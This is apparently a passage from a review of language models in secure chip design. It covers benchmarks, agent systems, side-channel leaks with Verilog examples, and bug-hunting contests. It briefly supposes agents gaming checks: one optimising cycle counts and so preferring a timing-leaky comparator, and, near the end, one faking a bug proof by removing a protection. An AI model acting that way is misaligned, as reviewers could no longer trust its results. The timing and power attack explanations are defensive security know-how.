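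Every model's designs became much more secure but noticeably less likely to work. GPT-5.6-Luna gained 24 points on security and lost 17.5 on function. On average, about five in six working designs were also secure, but fewer designs worked. Yang and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the functional loss. Their remedy is to write a functional draft first and add the protections afterwards, which assumes that the model does worse when it handles both at once. Overly strict protections that break specified behaviour could also be a cause.

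Asking models for a security analysis first raised the average security pass rate from 23.3% to 54.2%, nearly as high as the 59.4% reached when the prompt named the weakness. The joint rate rose to 45.6% with the analysis and 50.2% with the weakness named. Yang and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap and conclude that a model's own analysis can't replace CWE knowledge, but the analysis achieved about six-sevenths of the security gain from naming the weakness, without any outside knowledge. Like the stronger models in HardSecBench, these models mostly had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it until prompted.

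The plain-prompt results may not fully carry over to current agents, because the models ran without tools and in non-thinking mode, without the extended reasoning that many recent models can do before they answer. A model that reasons at length might carry out a security analysis unprompted and score closer to 54% than to 23%, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Working out the missing obligations

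The prompt that names a weakness leaves the hardest step to the model, which has to turn a general description into a rule about particular signals. Yang and colleagues built a system, RTL-Obliger, that does most of this step with ordinary software:

1. A language model reads the functional specification and lists every element that stores data, with its type, how long its data lasts and how sensitive it is. It also lists the operations on each element and when they happen. It can use only terms from a fixed vocabulary, so the message register in the AES example becomes a reusable register that holds a secret.
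2. A program that uses no language model compares the lists with rules drawn from the CWE entries. Each rule pairs a risky structure, such as a reusable secret register that the module writes to, with the protection it needs, such as clearing at completion.
3. Where the specification contains the risky structure but not the protection, the program fills in a sentence naming the signals concerned.
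4. A language model checks each of these candidate obligations against the specification and rejects those that don't apply. It can't add new ones.
5. A language model writes the design from the functional specification alone, then revises it to meet the remaining obligations. If none remain, it gets a general instruction to make the design more secure without changing its function.

The comparison in the middle is a subtraction. If W is the set of elements that the module writes in the risky way, and M is the set that the specification already protects, the uncovered elements are

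U = W \ M

and the rule applies when U isn't empty. For an AES block, W might be the message and the key. If the specification requires the module to clear the key at completion but is silent about the message, U contains only the message, and the obligation names that register. An engineer can trace the obligation back to a rule and a signal, which isn't possible with a model's unaided judgement.

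Yang and colleagues compared RTL-Obliger with two methods that look up security knowledge and add it to the prompt. The first, SecV (Fan et al.), uses a knowledge graph of linked facts, for instance that a faulty state machine leads to an undefined state. A language model starts from terms in the request and follows the links, up to three steps by default, until it has enough material to write the code.

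*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) was designed for software. It uses a model to summarise 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes into guidelines for each CWE type, and cuts the code examples down to the statements relevant to each fix. When a request comes in, a model drafts the code and guesses the likely cause of a vulnerability, and the system searches for matching guidelines and examples. This raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 4.8 percentage points on average over the next-best method. The system searches partly by the library functions that the draft calls, which have no close counterpart in Verilog. *SEEK* (2026), a later software method, criticises RESCUE for searching by similarity over largely unconnected items.

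These are the averages over the five models, in percent:

| Method | Function | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness named in the prompt | 60.1 | 59.4 | 50.2 |
| SecV | 55.0 | 60.6 | 49.6 |
| RESCUE | 56.9 | 63.8 | 51.4 |
| RTL-Obliger | 71.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SecV and RESCUE did about as well as the prompt that only names the weakness. RTL-Obliger beat them by 10 to 12 points on the joint rate, and most of its advantage came from the functional tests. Its pass rate was 15 points higher than RESCUE's on those tests but only 5.6 points higher on the security tests.

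Yang and colleagues had to rebuild SecV and RESCUE for their benchmark, and the originals might do better. The 49.6% is also far below the 82.6% that Fan et al. reported for SecV with GPT-4. Fan et al. counted a task as a success if at least one of five answers both worked and passed the security check, which happened in 19 of 23 tasks, whereas SecRTL-Gen scores every answer separately.

Yang and colleagues removed one component of RTL-Obliger at a time, using DeepSeek-v4-Pro, to see which mattered most. When a model, rather than the rule-matching program, proposed the obligations, the joint rate fell from 57.8% to 49.7%. Removing either the filter or the two-stage writing lowered the full system's rate by 2 to 3 points. They ran each reduced version only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

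### Where RTL-Obliger still fails

Of 9,800 attempts with RTL-Obliger, 3,765 failed at least one of the two testbenches. In 73% of the failures, the system had given the model obligations, but the revised code still failed. In 21%, the rules never flagged the relevant weakness, so the model received no obligation for it. In another 5%, the filter rejected every candidate. This kind of rejection was unusually common for GPT-5.6-Luna, accounting for 17.5% of its failures.

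About half of the failed designs failed both testbenches, so many of the failures involved ordinary functional errors and not just missing protections. Another 27% worked but were insecure. An agent would be most likely to accept these designs, since they would pass its functional tests.

The rules cover the same five families as the benchmark. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CWE doesn't list every necessary protection, so the rules can omit one, just as a functional specification can. The benchmark also leaves out side channels, deliberate disturbances to the chip's voltage or clock, and weaknesses that arise when several blocks work together. Many of OpenTitan's countermeasures address the first two.

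### Agents with a security tester

None of the results so far come from an agent that runs its own tests. To study such agents, Yang and colleagues used MAGE, in which several agents generate candidate designs, write testbenches, read the simulation results and debug. Their variant, Sec-MAGE, adds an agent that writes security tests and sends failures back for repair. They ran each once on all 392 tasks with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first two rows of the table are five-run averages for the same model without a test-and-debug loop, and the other rows are single runs.

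| Method | Function | Security | Both | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.4 | 14.5 | 8.4 | not reported |
| Security analysis first | 61.1 | 57.0 | 45.0 | not reported |
| MAGE | 71.9 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 34,900 |
| Sec-MAGE | 73.0 | 30.6 | 24.2 | 84,600 |
| RTL-Obliger | 67.9 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 9,700 |

MAGE's average security pass rate was almost the same as the plain prompt's, as the argument about incomplete specifications predicts. But MAGE didn't improve the average functional pass rate either, so the averages are a weak test of how a successful loop affects security. The VHDL results are more informative because MAGE did raise the functional rate there, from 63.3% to 74.5%. The security rate rose only from 9.6% to 12.2%. Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in HardSecBench, where functional feedback removed far more functional failures than security failures.

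The security tester roughly doubled the security pass rate without reducing function, as the security prompts had. But Sec-MAGE's joint rate was still far below the 45.0% that the same model reached by writing a security analysis first. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. The testing agent may have worked from the same incomplete specification and written tests for the wrong threats, which the design then passed. Yang and colleagues suggest combining explicit obligations with a light testing agent that steps in when function suffers. The exact figures deserve less weight than the five-run results because they come from a single run of one model, and the developers of a rival method adapted the agent systems.

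Other projects also use language models to test chip designs. *ASIC-Agent* (2025), a system that goes from a written specification to a layout, has a dedicated verification agent, but it does functional validation. In *SV-LLM* (2025), a group of agents for checking SoC security, one agent writes testbenches to confirm bugs that other agents suspect. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) describes a loop that gives a model a list of secure design rules for each CWE entry, has it write tests for them, and repairs the design if any test fails. The paper warns that people should review the tests, because a false pass ends the loop with the flaw still in place.

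Measuring test coverage can't replace security testing. *AgentDV* (2026), tried on OpenTitan blocks, uses coverage to guide an agent towards better tests. But coverage only reveals existing code that no test reached. The AES register has no code for clearing the message, so coverage can't reveal the omission.

In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether security information improves the tests that models write. For each of 31 tasks derived from HardSecBench, they made four copies of the correct design and weakened a protection in each, for a total of 124 altered copies. The models received functional information only, a general security context or explicit security requirements, and never saw the altered copies. The experiment failed because the software that ran the tests enforced a rule about resets that the models' instructions didn't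 contain, and only 9 of 1,860 attempts complied with it. The researchers therefore reported no comparison between the prompts.

A test generator that uses no AI, only a fixed template written by hand, caught 36 of the 124 weakened designs with tests 32 steps long and 75 with tests 64 steps long. Tests 128 steps long caught only three more.

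## Can a design pass every test and still leak secrets?

A design can give the right answer every time and still leak secrets. The AES block that kept old messages left a forbidden value where software could read it, so a suitable test could find the flaw. Other circuits never output a wrong or forbidden value, but an observer can learn a secret from how long they take or how much power they draw. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, say that such side-channel leaks can come from power use, timing variations and the traces that speculative execution leaves in a processor's cache. Yang and colleagues left side channels out of their benchmark.

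### Noninterference

Information flows from a secret to an output if changing the secret can change the output. A design satisfies noninterference if no information flows from its secrets to anything an observer can see. Let p stand for the public inputs, s and s′ for any two values of the secret, and O(p, s) for everything the observer sees, tick by tick. The condition is

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for all p, s and s′

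If two runs start in the same state, receive the same public inputs and differ only in the secret, the observer must see the same things at the same ticks. A result that arrives one tick later in one run breaks this condition, even if its value is the same.

A functional test compares one run with an expected answer. Noninterference requires that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets produce the same visible outputs at every clock tick. A design can violate this requirement even when both runs give the correct answer. A formal tool can check noninterference by making two copies of the design, one for each run, and proving that their visible outputs always match. Doubling the design makes the tool more likely to run out of time or memory.

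Most security hardware can't satisfy the condition in full. An encrypted message depends on the key, and a password checker's answer depends on the password. Designers exempt these outputs and require everything else, including the timing, to be independent of the secret. A tool can't decide what to exempt, and an overly broad exemption can hide a real leak.

### A comparator that stops too early

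A device that receives a firmware update often checks a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute. The chip works out the correct tag itself and compares it with the one that came with the update. The following circuit compares two 16-byte tags, one byte per tick:

```verilog
always @(posedge clock)
  if (start) begin
    index <= 0; busy <= 1; done <= 0; match <= 0;
  end else if (busy) begin
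    if (guess[index] != tag[index]) begin
      busy <= 0; done <= 1;
    end else if (index == 15) begin
      busy <= 0; done <= 1; match <= 1;
    end else
      index <= index + 1;
  end
```

The circuit stops at the first wrong byte, so done comes on after one tick if the first byte of the guess is wrong, and after two if the first is right and the second is wrong. Someone who can time the circuit can therefore keep the same update, try all 256 values of the first byte, see which one takes longer, and then do the same for the next byte. The match signal confirms the last byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, and about 2,000 on average, while blind guessing takes up to 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a million tries a second, the timing attack takes at most about four milliseconds and blind guessing up to about 10^25 years.

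The attacker needs to measure time precisely enough, or repeat each attempt until the noise averages out, and the chip has to allow thousands of failed attempts. A limit on failed attempts would stop the attack, but a functional specification may not include one.

The circuit passes every functional test because match is always right when done comes on. Even a test of all 2^256 combinations of guess and tag would find no error, and a formal proof that match is correct would succeed. An agent that has to reduce average clock cycles would have a reason to prefer this version.

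The repair is to examine every byte, whatever the earlier ones were:

```verilog
wire [7:0] next_diff = diff | (guess[index] ^ tag[index]);

always @(posedge clock)
  if (start) begin
    index <= 0; busy <= 1; done <= 0; match <= 0; diff <= 0;
  end else if (busy) begin
    diff  <= next_diff;
    index <= index + 1;
    if (index == 15) begin
      busy <= 0; done <= 1; match <= (next_diff == 0);
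    end
  end
```

The `^` operator gives zero when two bytes are equal, and `|` records any difference found so far. The circuit now always takes 16 ticks. A designer with room for more gates could instead compare all 128 bits in one tick. Either way, an ordinary assertion can express the protection, for example by requiring `done` to come on exactly 16 ticks after `start`.

### Following secrets through a circuit

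Information-flow tracking is an established way to look for such leaks. A tool labels each secret bit and follows the labels through the logic. A crude rule for an AND gate labels the output if either input has a label. A more precise rule also considers the input values, so if one input is a public zero, the output gets no label because it is zero whatever the secret is.

In the first comparator, the secret tag determines when `done` comes on, so `done` gets a label and the tool reports a leak. In the repaired version, `done` depends only on the counter and gets no label. `match` gets a label in both versions, and the designer has to exempt it.

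*LLM-IFT* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) describes the weaknesses of conventional information-flow tracking tools. Gate-Level Information Flow Tracking (GLIFT) adds logic that carries a label for every bit, and the overhead becomes too great on a large SoC. CellIFT adds its tracking logic to larger building blocks instead of single gates, but the overhead is still substantial. Static methods, which analyse the code without running it, tend to report flows that can't happen. Dynamic methods, which track labels during a simulation, can miss a flow that the simulation never triggers.

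LLM-IFT uses a language model to track information flow. Ordinary software extracts the modules of a design and sorts them so that each one comes after the modules it depends on. The model examines them in that order, using the code of the current module and the findings from earlier ones. Finally, it decides whether a complete path leads from a secret to an exposed output and lists the steps.

Mashnoor and colleagues tested the system on designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware trojans. They used 14 designs whose trojans leak information and 14 without leaks, along with five OpenTitan modules, three of which had an inserted bug. The table shows the results, in percent, for analyzing a design module by module and for giving it to the model without that breakdown.

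| Model | Correct, no breakdown | False positives, no breakdown | Correct, by module | False positives, by module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.29 | 71.4 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.5 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen Plus | 68.75 | 62.5 | 81.25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 100 | 81.25 | 37.5 |

Without the breakdown, the models flagged most of the clean designs, and Llama 3.3 flagged all of them. The breakdown removed most of these errors.

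The perfect scores come from a small set of designs. Mashnoor and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates from 16 designs, eight of them clean, although their full set has 33. A tool that wrongly flags 30% of clean designs would still flag none of eight about 6% of the time. GPT-4o's percentages without the breakdown fit 14 designs but not 16, so the rows may not cover the same set. The Trust-Hub designs have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. All the tests used benchmark designs, none of them written by a language model, and most of the leaks were deliberate.

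The comparison also leaves out GLIFT and CellIFT, so it doesn't show whether a language model raises fewer false alarms than they do. If a static tool with sound rules finds no flow, none exists in the logic it analysed, but a language model's verdict that a design is clean doesn't guarantee this. The model's most useful output may be its list of steps, since an engineer can check a suspected path with a simulation or a formal tool. Mashnoor and colleagues plan to use formal verification in future work.

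### Leaks through power

The repaired comparator always takes the same time, but the power it draws can still reveal the tag. A gate uses most of its power when its output switches. On the first tick, the number of bits that switch in the diff register equals the number of bits that differ between the first byte of the guess and the first byte of the tag. If the guessed byte is right, none switch. The circuit satisfies noninterference for an observer who sees only its outputs, but not for one who can also measure its power.

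Correlation power analysis uses this effect to find encryption keys. An attacker records the power drawn during many encryptions. For each possible value of one key byte, the attacker then predicts how much power a particular step would draw in each encryption. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably correct. Because the attacker tests each byte separately, a 16-byte AES key takes only 4,096 guesses.

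Engineers can look for this kind of leak before manufacture. In *Power Side-Channel Analysis of the CVA6 RISC-V Core at the RTL Level*, Farnaghinejad, Porsia and colleagues (2025) used a tool called VeriSide to estimate the power that the CVA6 processor draws while it runs AES software. They found enough leakage to recover the key.

Leakage depends on synthesis as well as on the RTL code. *PoSyn* (2025) describes a synthesis method that chooses gates to reduce power leakage, and compares it with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. On one AES benchmark, a differential power attack, which compares average power between groups of recordings, succeeded 65% of the time against the Yosys netlist and 5% of the time against PoSyn's. The success rate of correlation analysis fell from 75% to 8%. Only 19% of the cells differed, and both netlists would pass a functional test.

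### Masking

Masking splits each secret into random pieces, called shares, so that no single piece reveals anything. With two shares, a secret bit a becomes a₀ and a₁, where a₀ is random and a₀ ⊕ a₁ = a (⊕ means exclusive or). A design with d shares is meant to withstand an attacker who combines d − 1 measurements.

Exclusive or is easy to compute on shares, because the circuit can handle each share separately. An AND gate is harder, because its result mixes the shares:

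a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

Domain-oriented masking, a common method, adds a fresh random bit r to the mixed terms and produces two output shares:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The random bit cancels when the shares are combined, so c₀ ⊕ c₁ = a·b. The circuit stores the bracketed terms in registers for one clock cycle before using them. Without the registers, signals that arrive at slightly different times could make a gate briefly combine shares that should stay apart. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) notes that correct, efficient circuits of this kind are hard to design, which is why designers build masked hardware from ready-made gadgets.

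Suppose a mistake fixes r at zero. The outputs still combine to a·b for every input, so all functional tests pass. But c₀ becomes a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, which equals a₀·b. If b is 0, c₀ is always 0, and if b is 1, c₀ varies at random. The average power that wire uses therefore depends on the secret b.

Formal tools can catch this mistake because they check whether the values on the wires depend on the secret. REBECCA does this for masked hardware, and *aLEAKator* (2025) covers both masked hardware and masked software. Their proofs hold for a model of what the attacker can measure, and a real chip may leak in ways that the model omits.

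### The standard leakage test

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) looks for leaks in power measurements without attempting to recover the key. Engineers record the power for two groups of inputs and compare the averages at each moment:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m is the average power of a group, v is its variance, and n is the number of recordings. The design fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment.

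*Kalyna Block Cipher* (2026) applies the test to hardware for Kalyna, a Ukrainian encryption standard, using power simulated from the finished layout. One group has 10,000 random messages and keys, and the other has 10,000 chosen to produce at least one zero byte after each operation in the fourth round of encryption. A countermeasure that hides the data's effect on power reduced the leakage but made the hardware slightly more complex.

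The 4.5 threshold is much stricter than the 95% confidence the paper equates it with. With this many recordings, chance alone pushes t past 4.5 about seven times in a million, whereas 95% confidence corresponds to a threshold of about 2. The strict threshold is useful because a recording can contain thousands of moments. Over 10,000 moments, a threshold of 2 would produce hundreds of false alarms, but 4.5 would usually produce none.

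The result also depends on how many recordings the engineers make. If both groups have 10,000 recordings and equal variance, the test detects differences as small as about 6% of the standard deviation. With a million in each group, it detects differences as small as about 0.6%. A design that passes may therefore fail when the engineers make more recordings, though it may still be hard to attack.

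NetlistWhisperer tries to predict leaks without the slow power simulations. According to Knechtel and colleagues' review of language models in secure hardware design, several fine-tuned GPT models examine a netlist and vote on which wires leak. Voting helps because leaky wires are rare. If one wire in a hundred leaks, a model that never reports a leak is right 99% of the time. The system then writes a protected version of the design with domain-oriented masking.

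Three of the tool's developers wrote the review, which gives no figure for how much leakage remains in the protected designs. Engineers can use a prediction to decide where to look first, but they would still need to run TVLA on the resulting design. A formal masking tool could also catch errors such as a missing random bit.

### Model-written cryptographic hardware

There appear to be few direct measurements of side-channel leakage in model-written hardware. *LeakyHDL* (Awal, Di Campli and colleagues, 2026) investigates security vulnerabilities in such code and lists side channels and cryptographic hardware among its keywords. Other projects that use models to build cryptographic hardware mostly report whether it works and how fast and compact it is.

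*LLM4PQC* (Perera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from C reference programs for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. GPT-5.2 extracted the slowest routines and wrote tests with known answers, then o3-mini rewrote the routines so that Catapult, a high-level synthesis tool, could turn them into RTL code. Compiler errors, test results and figures for area and speed guided the revisions.

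Perera and colleagues tried five routines from three schemes, Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon, ten times each. All ten attempts succeeded for three of the routines, seven for another, and four for Falcon's sampler, which draws random numbers for digital signatures. An attempt succeeded if the code compiled, produced the known correct answers and met timing. Meeting timing means that signals settle within each clock cycle, not that the running time is independent of secrets. Perera and colleagues report no test for timing or power leaks.

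Such a test would matter most for the sampler. This routine draws a candidate number, keeps or rejects it at random, and repeats until it keeps one, so its running time varies. This is harmless if the number of rounds doesn't depend on the key. Falcon's reference code scales the chance of acceptance by a factor intended to ensure this, and the published rewritten version still contains the line that does the scaling. But the optimisation loop also changes how the hardware schedules the work, and if that made the running time depend on the key, a known-answer test would not detect it.

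Knechtel and colleagues, who include three of LLM4PQC's developers, say in their review that its prompts enforce constant-time execution. But the two prompts that Perera and colleagues print deal with memory allocation and data structures, and their success criteria don't include constant timing. Even a prompt that required constant-time execution would not show that the resulting hardware achieved it. The review also describes an extension, LLM4SecurePQC, as producing accelerators that resist side-channel attacks, but the review gives no leakage measurements.

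The generated circuits are also unusually compact. On an FPGA, the Kyber routine used 146 lookup tables (the device's basic logic units) and took 5,639 clock cycles, while a hand-made design used 4,834 tables and took 277 cycles. A small circuit that does one thing at a time may be easier to attack through its power use, because less unrelated activity hides the signal, but nobody has shown this for these designs.

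*Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes a similar workflow, in which a model also helps decide which parts of a program to move into hardware. It evaluates performance, area and power, but the power figure measures how much the circuit consumes, not whether that consumption varies with the key.

### Processors that run ahead

Fast processors guess which way a program will branch and start the next instructions early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but the abandoned instructions may already have loaded data into the cache. In a Spectre attack, a program then times its own memory accesses to find out what was loaded.

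Design Conductor's agent compared its processor's registers and memory accesses with those of a reference simulator, but that check can't rule out this leak. The registers end up with the right values even when the processor leaks, and a reference simulator such as Spike doesn't model how long each instruction takes on the new processor. Itoh and Kadomoto showed that agents can already build processors that execute instructions out of order, so model-written designs could have this leak too.

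One way to check a design for leaks is to write a leakage contract, a precise statement of what a processor may reveal while it runs a program, and then prove that the hardware reveals no more than that. This property is a form of noninterference: any two runs that are indistinguishable under the contract must also look the same to the attacker, including in their timing. Yang and colleagues cite work that applies such contracts to open-source processors.

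## How good are language models at finding security bugs in chip designs?

Much of the evidence on finding security bugs in chips comes from contests in which the organisers plant the bugs. Chipmakers keep their designs secret, so outside researchers seldom see a commercial design with its flaws still in it. Hack@DAC, the first of these contests, began in 2018 and is named after the Design Automation Conference. Hack@SEC, Hack@CHES and Hack@DATE later used the same format at other conferences. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the organisers, counts 15 contests with more than 1,600 participants.

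### How the contests work

HACK@DAC's organisers take an open-source SoC, in recent years OpenTitan, and insert bugs modelled on flaws in real products into its RTL code. Each team gets the altered code, its documentation and commercial design tools, and may search in any way it likes. For every bug, the team reports the location, matching CWE entry, severity and consequences, and supplies an exploit, meaning a test or program that carries out the attack. Experts score the reports. In 2023, the best teams from a qualifying round had 48 hours to search the final design and could earn bonus points for clever automation, according to SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)*.

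*When a Patch is Not Enough* describes the first contest, in which 54 teams spent 12 weeks looking for bugs, mostly by simulating the designs and reading the code. The researchers had planted more than 30 bugs in two RISC-V designs, based on published errata and vulnerability reports. The bugs included missing cases, wrong conditions and flipped bits. At least one bug was not found by any team. The researchers then wrote an attack that exploited such a bug to take over the system remotely, using only software.

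The researchers also ran the formal tools that chipmakers use, and some bugs escaped those too. They used the name HardFails for bugs that evade existing checks and that software can exploit. Bugs that depend on how several modules interact were especially hard to find. These results are the nearest thing to a human baseline, but a model's score on a later contest can't be compared directly with them because the designs and bugs differ.

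### Teams that used models

The winners of Hack@DATE 2025, a four-person team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, combined two uses of language models, according to their poster, HASS Lab's *HACK@DATE 2025 RISC-V 硬件漏洞挖掘竞赛* (2025). They used retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, as SecV and RESCUE do. They also used a reasoning model to help with formal analysis by writing security properties and turning them into assertions to verify. The team reports submitting 43 bugs and 21 working exploits over the two rounds, and it beat 26 other teams. The counts don't separate the bugs that the models found from those that the team members found.

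The South Korean runners-up at Hack@CHES 2026 also paired a model with ordinary software. Pressian's *DGIST, 세계 하드웨어 보안 경진대회 준우승...AI로 반도체 취약점 잡았다* (2026) reports that the team submitted 20 findings and exploit checks. One of its tools looked for secrets that the design fails to clear, and another compared the security specification with the code. The team also had a model read the code, then tested suspicious places in simulation.

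*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what each method finds. The team competed at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at Hack@CHES in 2025, and used five kinds of technique on OpenTitan. Two of these are linting, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a simulated design large numbers of automatically varied inputs. The table lists examples of what each technique found, with formal verification split into its two forms.

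| Technique | Examples of bugs found |
|---|---|
| Simulation with the project's tests | AES keys not fully wiped; debug access left on in production chips; a delayed error signal |
| Formal proof of properties | Software can read the key of the HMAC block, which computes keyed checksums; a faulty write wipes that block's secrets |
| Formal information-flow analysis | Parts of the AES key reach registers that software can read |
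| Lint | The HMAC wipe bug; error detection that depends on a signal with no assigned value; a skipped integrity check of the boot ROM |
| Language model (GPT-4o) | Both HMAC bugs; a fixed setting that disables the masking of AES |
| Fuzzing, guided by a model | A failure alarm in the random-number source that never changes; a wrong comparison in an access check |

Two of the three examples credited to the language model also appear among the formal results. The third, the masking bug, would pass functional tests, but a reader who knows what the setting does can spot it in the text.

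The HMAC wipe bug shows how small a planted flaw can be. Simplified to one line, it looks like this:

```verilog
// intended
assign wipe_enable = address_match && write && !bus_error;

// with the planted bug
assign wipe_enable = address_match && write && bus_error;
```

With the bug, a faulty write wipes the secret registers and a correct one doesn't. A formal tool finds the flaw if someone writes an assertion that a faulty write must never wipe anything. A model that reads the file may notice the missing exclamation mark, especially if the lines for neighbouring registers all have one.

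Paria and colleagues had the model examine one module at a time, with a short list of CWE entries that suited the module's function. The model wrote an assertion for each suspected bug. The researchers checked every assertion themselves, since models can get the clock, the reset or the signal names wrong. They confirmed suspected bugs by simulation or formal proof. The largest groups of bugs they reported were failures to clear secrets and exposure of secrets.

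Texas A&M University's SETH Lab organised the *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), a contest at the 2026 Design Automation Conference for agents that, with minimal human help, find flaws, plant trojans or defeat schemes for disguising a netlist. The organisers scheduled the finals for 26 July 2026, but a month later their page listed no winners or scores. The judging criteria also included autonomy, innovation and the quality of a live dashboard, so even a winning score would not measure the share of bugs an agent found.

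### MARVEL's supervisor and its agents

Contest results mix the work of people and models. Collini, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *MARVEL*, measured a system that runs without human help. A supervisor agent directs six other agents, called executors, and all of them run on the same model. The search of one block of an SoC goes as follows:

1. The supervisor reads the block's documentation and lists the security properties it should have, such as who may write to a register.
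2. It chooses an executor and gives it a task, usually a property and a file to check.
3. The executor runs its tool and interprets the output. If the tool reports an error, the executor can correct its request and try again.
4. The supervisor accepts the suspected bug, asks another executor for a second check, or reads the code itself.
5. When it has covered the properties, it writes a report with the location of each bug.

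Three executors operate conventional tools. The linter agent picks relevant checks from 1,255 lint rules and filters the warnings, the assertion agent writes assertions for a formal tool, and the simulator agent runs the block's existing tests. The other three depend mainly on language models and text comparison. One looks up the most relevant CWE entry, and another searches for lines that resemble a known buggy line. The anomaly agent groups similar assignments and examines those that fit no group.

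Collini and colleagues ran the system with GPT-5 on 12 OpenTitan blocks from the Hack@DATE 2025 final. The blocks contained 39 planted bugs. The system produced 51 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed the reports independently, then resolved their disagreements. They judged 19 to be valid vulnerabilities and 14 to be warnings, meaning that the report was partly right or relevant to security but described no exploitable flaw. The other 18 were hallucinations, meaning that the report was wrong.

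The system found 49% of the planted bugs. Results varied a lot between blocks. It found all three bugs in the HMAC block but only one of ten in the controller for one-time-programmable memory, which holds permanent settings and secrets.

The linter agent identified and located 10 of the 19 valid bugs, the simulator agent four and the anomaly agent three. The CWE agent found none on its own, though it helped with others. The CWE and anomaly agents were involved in the most hallucinated reports. The researchers note that neither relies on conventional design tools.

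### What 51 reports cost a reviewer

Collini and colleagues give a precision of 51%, which is the 19 valid bugs divided by the 37 reports that were either valid bugs or hallucinations. This leaves out the warnings. A reviewer has to read all 51 reports, and only 19 of them (37%) lead to a real bug.

The researchers assume 20 minutes of an engineer's time per report. At that rate, the reading takes 17 hours, of which six go on hallucinations and nearly five on warnings. The cost per real bug is

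51 reports × 20 minutes ÷ 19 bugs ≈ 54 minutes

Running the model costs about $3 per block, or about $36 for all 12. The review costs far more, at $1,700 if an engineer's hour costs $100.

Nobody measured the 20 minutes, and disproving a plausible report may take much longer than confirming a correct one. If each hallucination took two hours to dismiss and the other reports still took 20 minutes, the review would take 47 hours, or about two and a half hours per real bug. The researchers could also check the original OpenTitan code when they were unsure, but an engineer reviewing a new design has no correct version to check.

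Reports about clean blocks add to the reviewer's work. Three of the 12 blocks had no planted bugs, but they produced 18 reports, nine of them hallucinations and nine warnings. That is six reports per clean block, against fewer than four per block with bugs, so a long list of reports does not indicate that a block is flawed. In a design where most blocks are sound, reviewers would spend more of their time on false reports. Reviewing the reports would also not recover the 20 bugs that MARVEL missed.

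### Looking up known weaknesses

MARVEL's CWE agent retrieves one matching entry at a time. *SecureRAG-RTL* (Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues, 2026) builds a system around that step. First, a model turned 50 hardware CWE entries into short summaries with keywords and examples of flawed and safe code. To check a module, a model summarises it and a small program extracts keywords such as "key" or "JTAG" (a debug port). The system then retrieves the ten entries closest in meaning. A model checks the module against each one, answers yes or no, and quotes the code it considers vulnerable.

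Researchers tested 18 models on 14 flawed modules, each with a different type of vulnerability. The modules came from the 2021 Hack@DAC contest, and the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves. The table shows the average percentage of flaws detected.

| Models | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 4 billion parameters) | 14.3 | 40.5 |
| Medium (up to 11 billion) | 29.8 | 52.4 |
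| Leading commercial models | 50.0 | 90.5 |

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected all 14. GPT-5's count rose from eight to 12. Gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but each module counts for seven percentage points, so the scores are too coarse to rank the better models.

Hasan and colleagues give no count of false reports. Every module in the test set had a flaw, and the model could report any or all of ten weaknesses for each one, so a model that reported too many would still score well. They did measure how closely the quoted code matched the flawed lines, and for one of the 14 modules the match for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 4%. The detection score counts that module as a success, although an engineer with that report might not have found the bug. The system also doesn't run the design to check the flaws it reports.

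### Tests that demonstrate a bug

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, make such tests part of the search. Their system looks for bugs in roots of trust, the chips or blocks that check a computer's software at startup. It has agents for six steps:

1. One agent studies the project and summarises which parts trust which. It also notes intentional oddities, such as repeated checks that guard against electrical tampering.
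2. Auditor agents examine one file each and list suspected bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates.
4. A reviewer agent, with instructions to be sceptical, rejects suspicions that the source code doesn't support.
5. For each survivor, an agent tries to write a proof-of-concept test, which triggers the bug in the project's own test system. For RTL code, this is a testbench for Verilator, an open-source simulator.
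6. The reviewer agent examines the test and its output. It rejects tests that replace the code in question or that would pass whether or not the bug existed.

Ordinary software also compares the files before and after step 5. If the agent changed anything besides test and build files, the test doesn't count. Without this check, an agent could "prove" a bug that it created by removing a protection.

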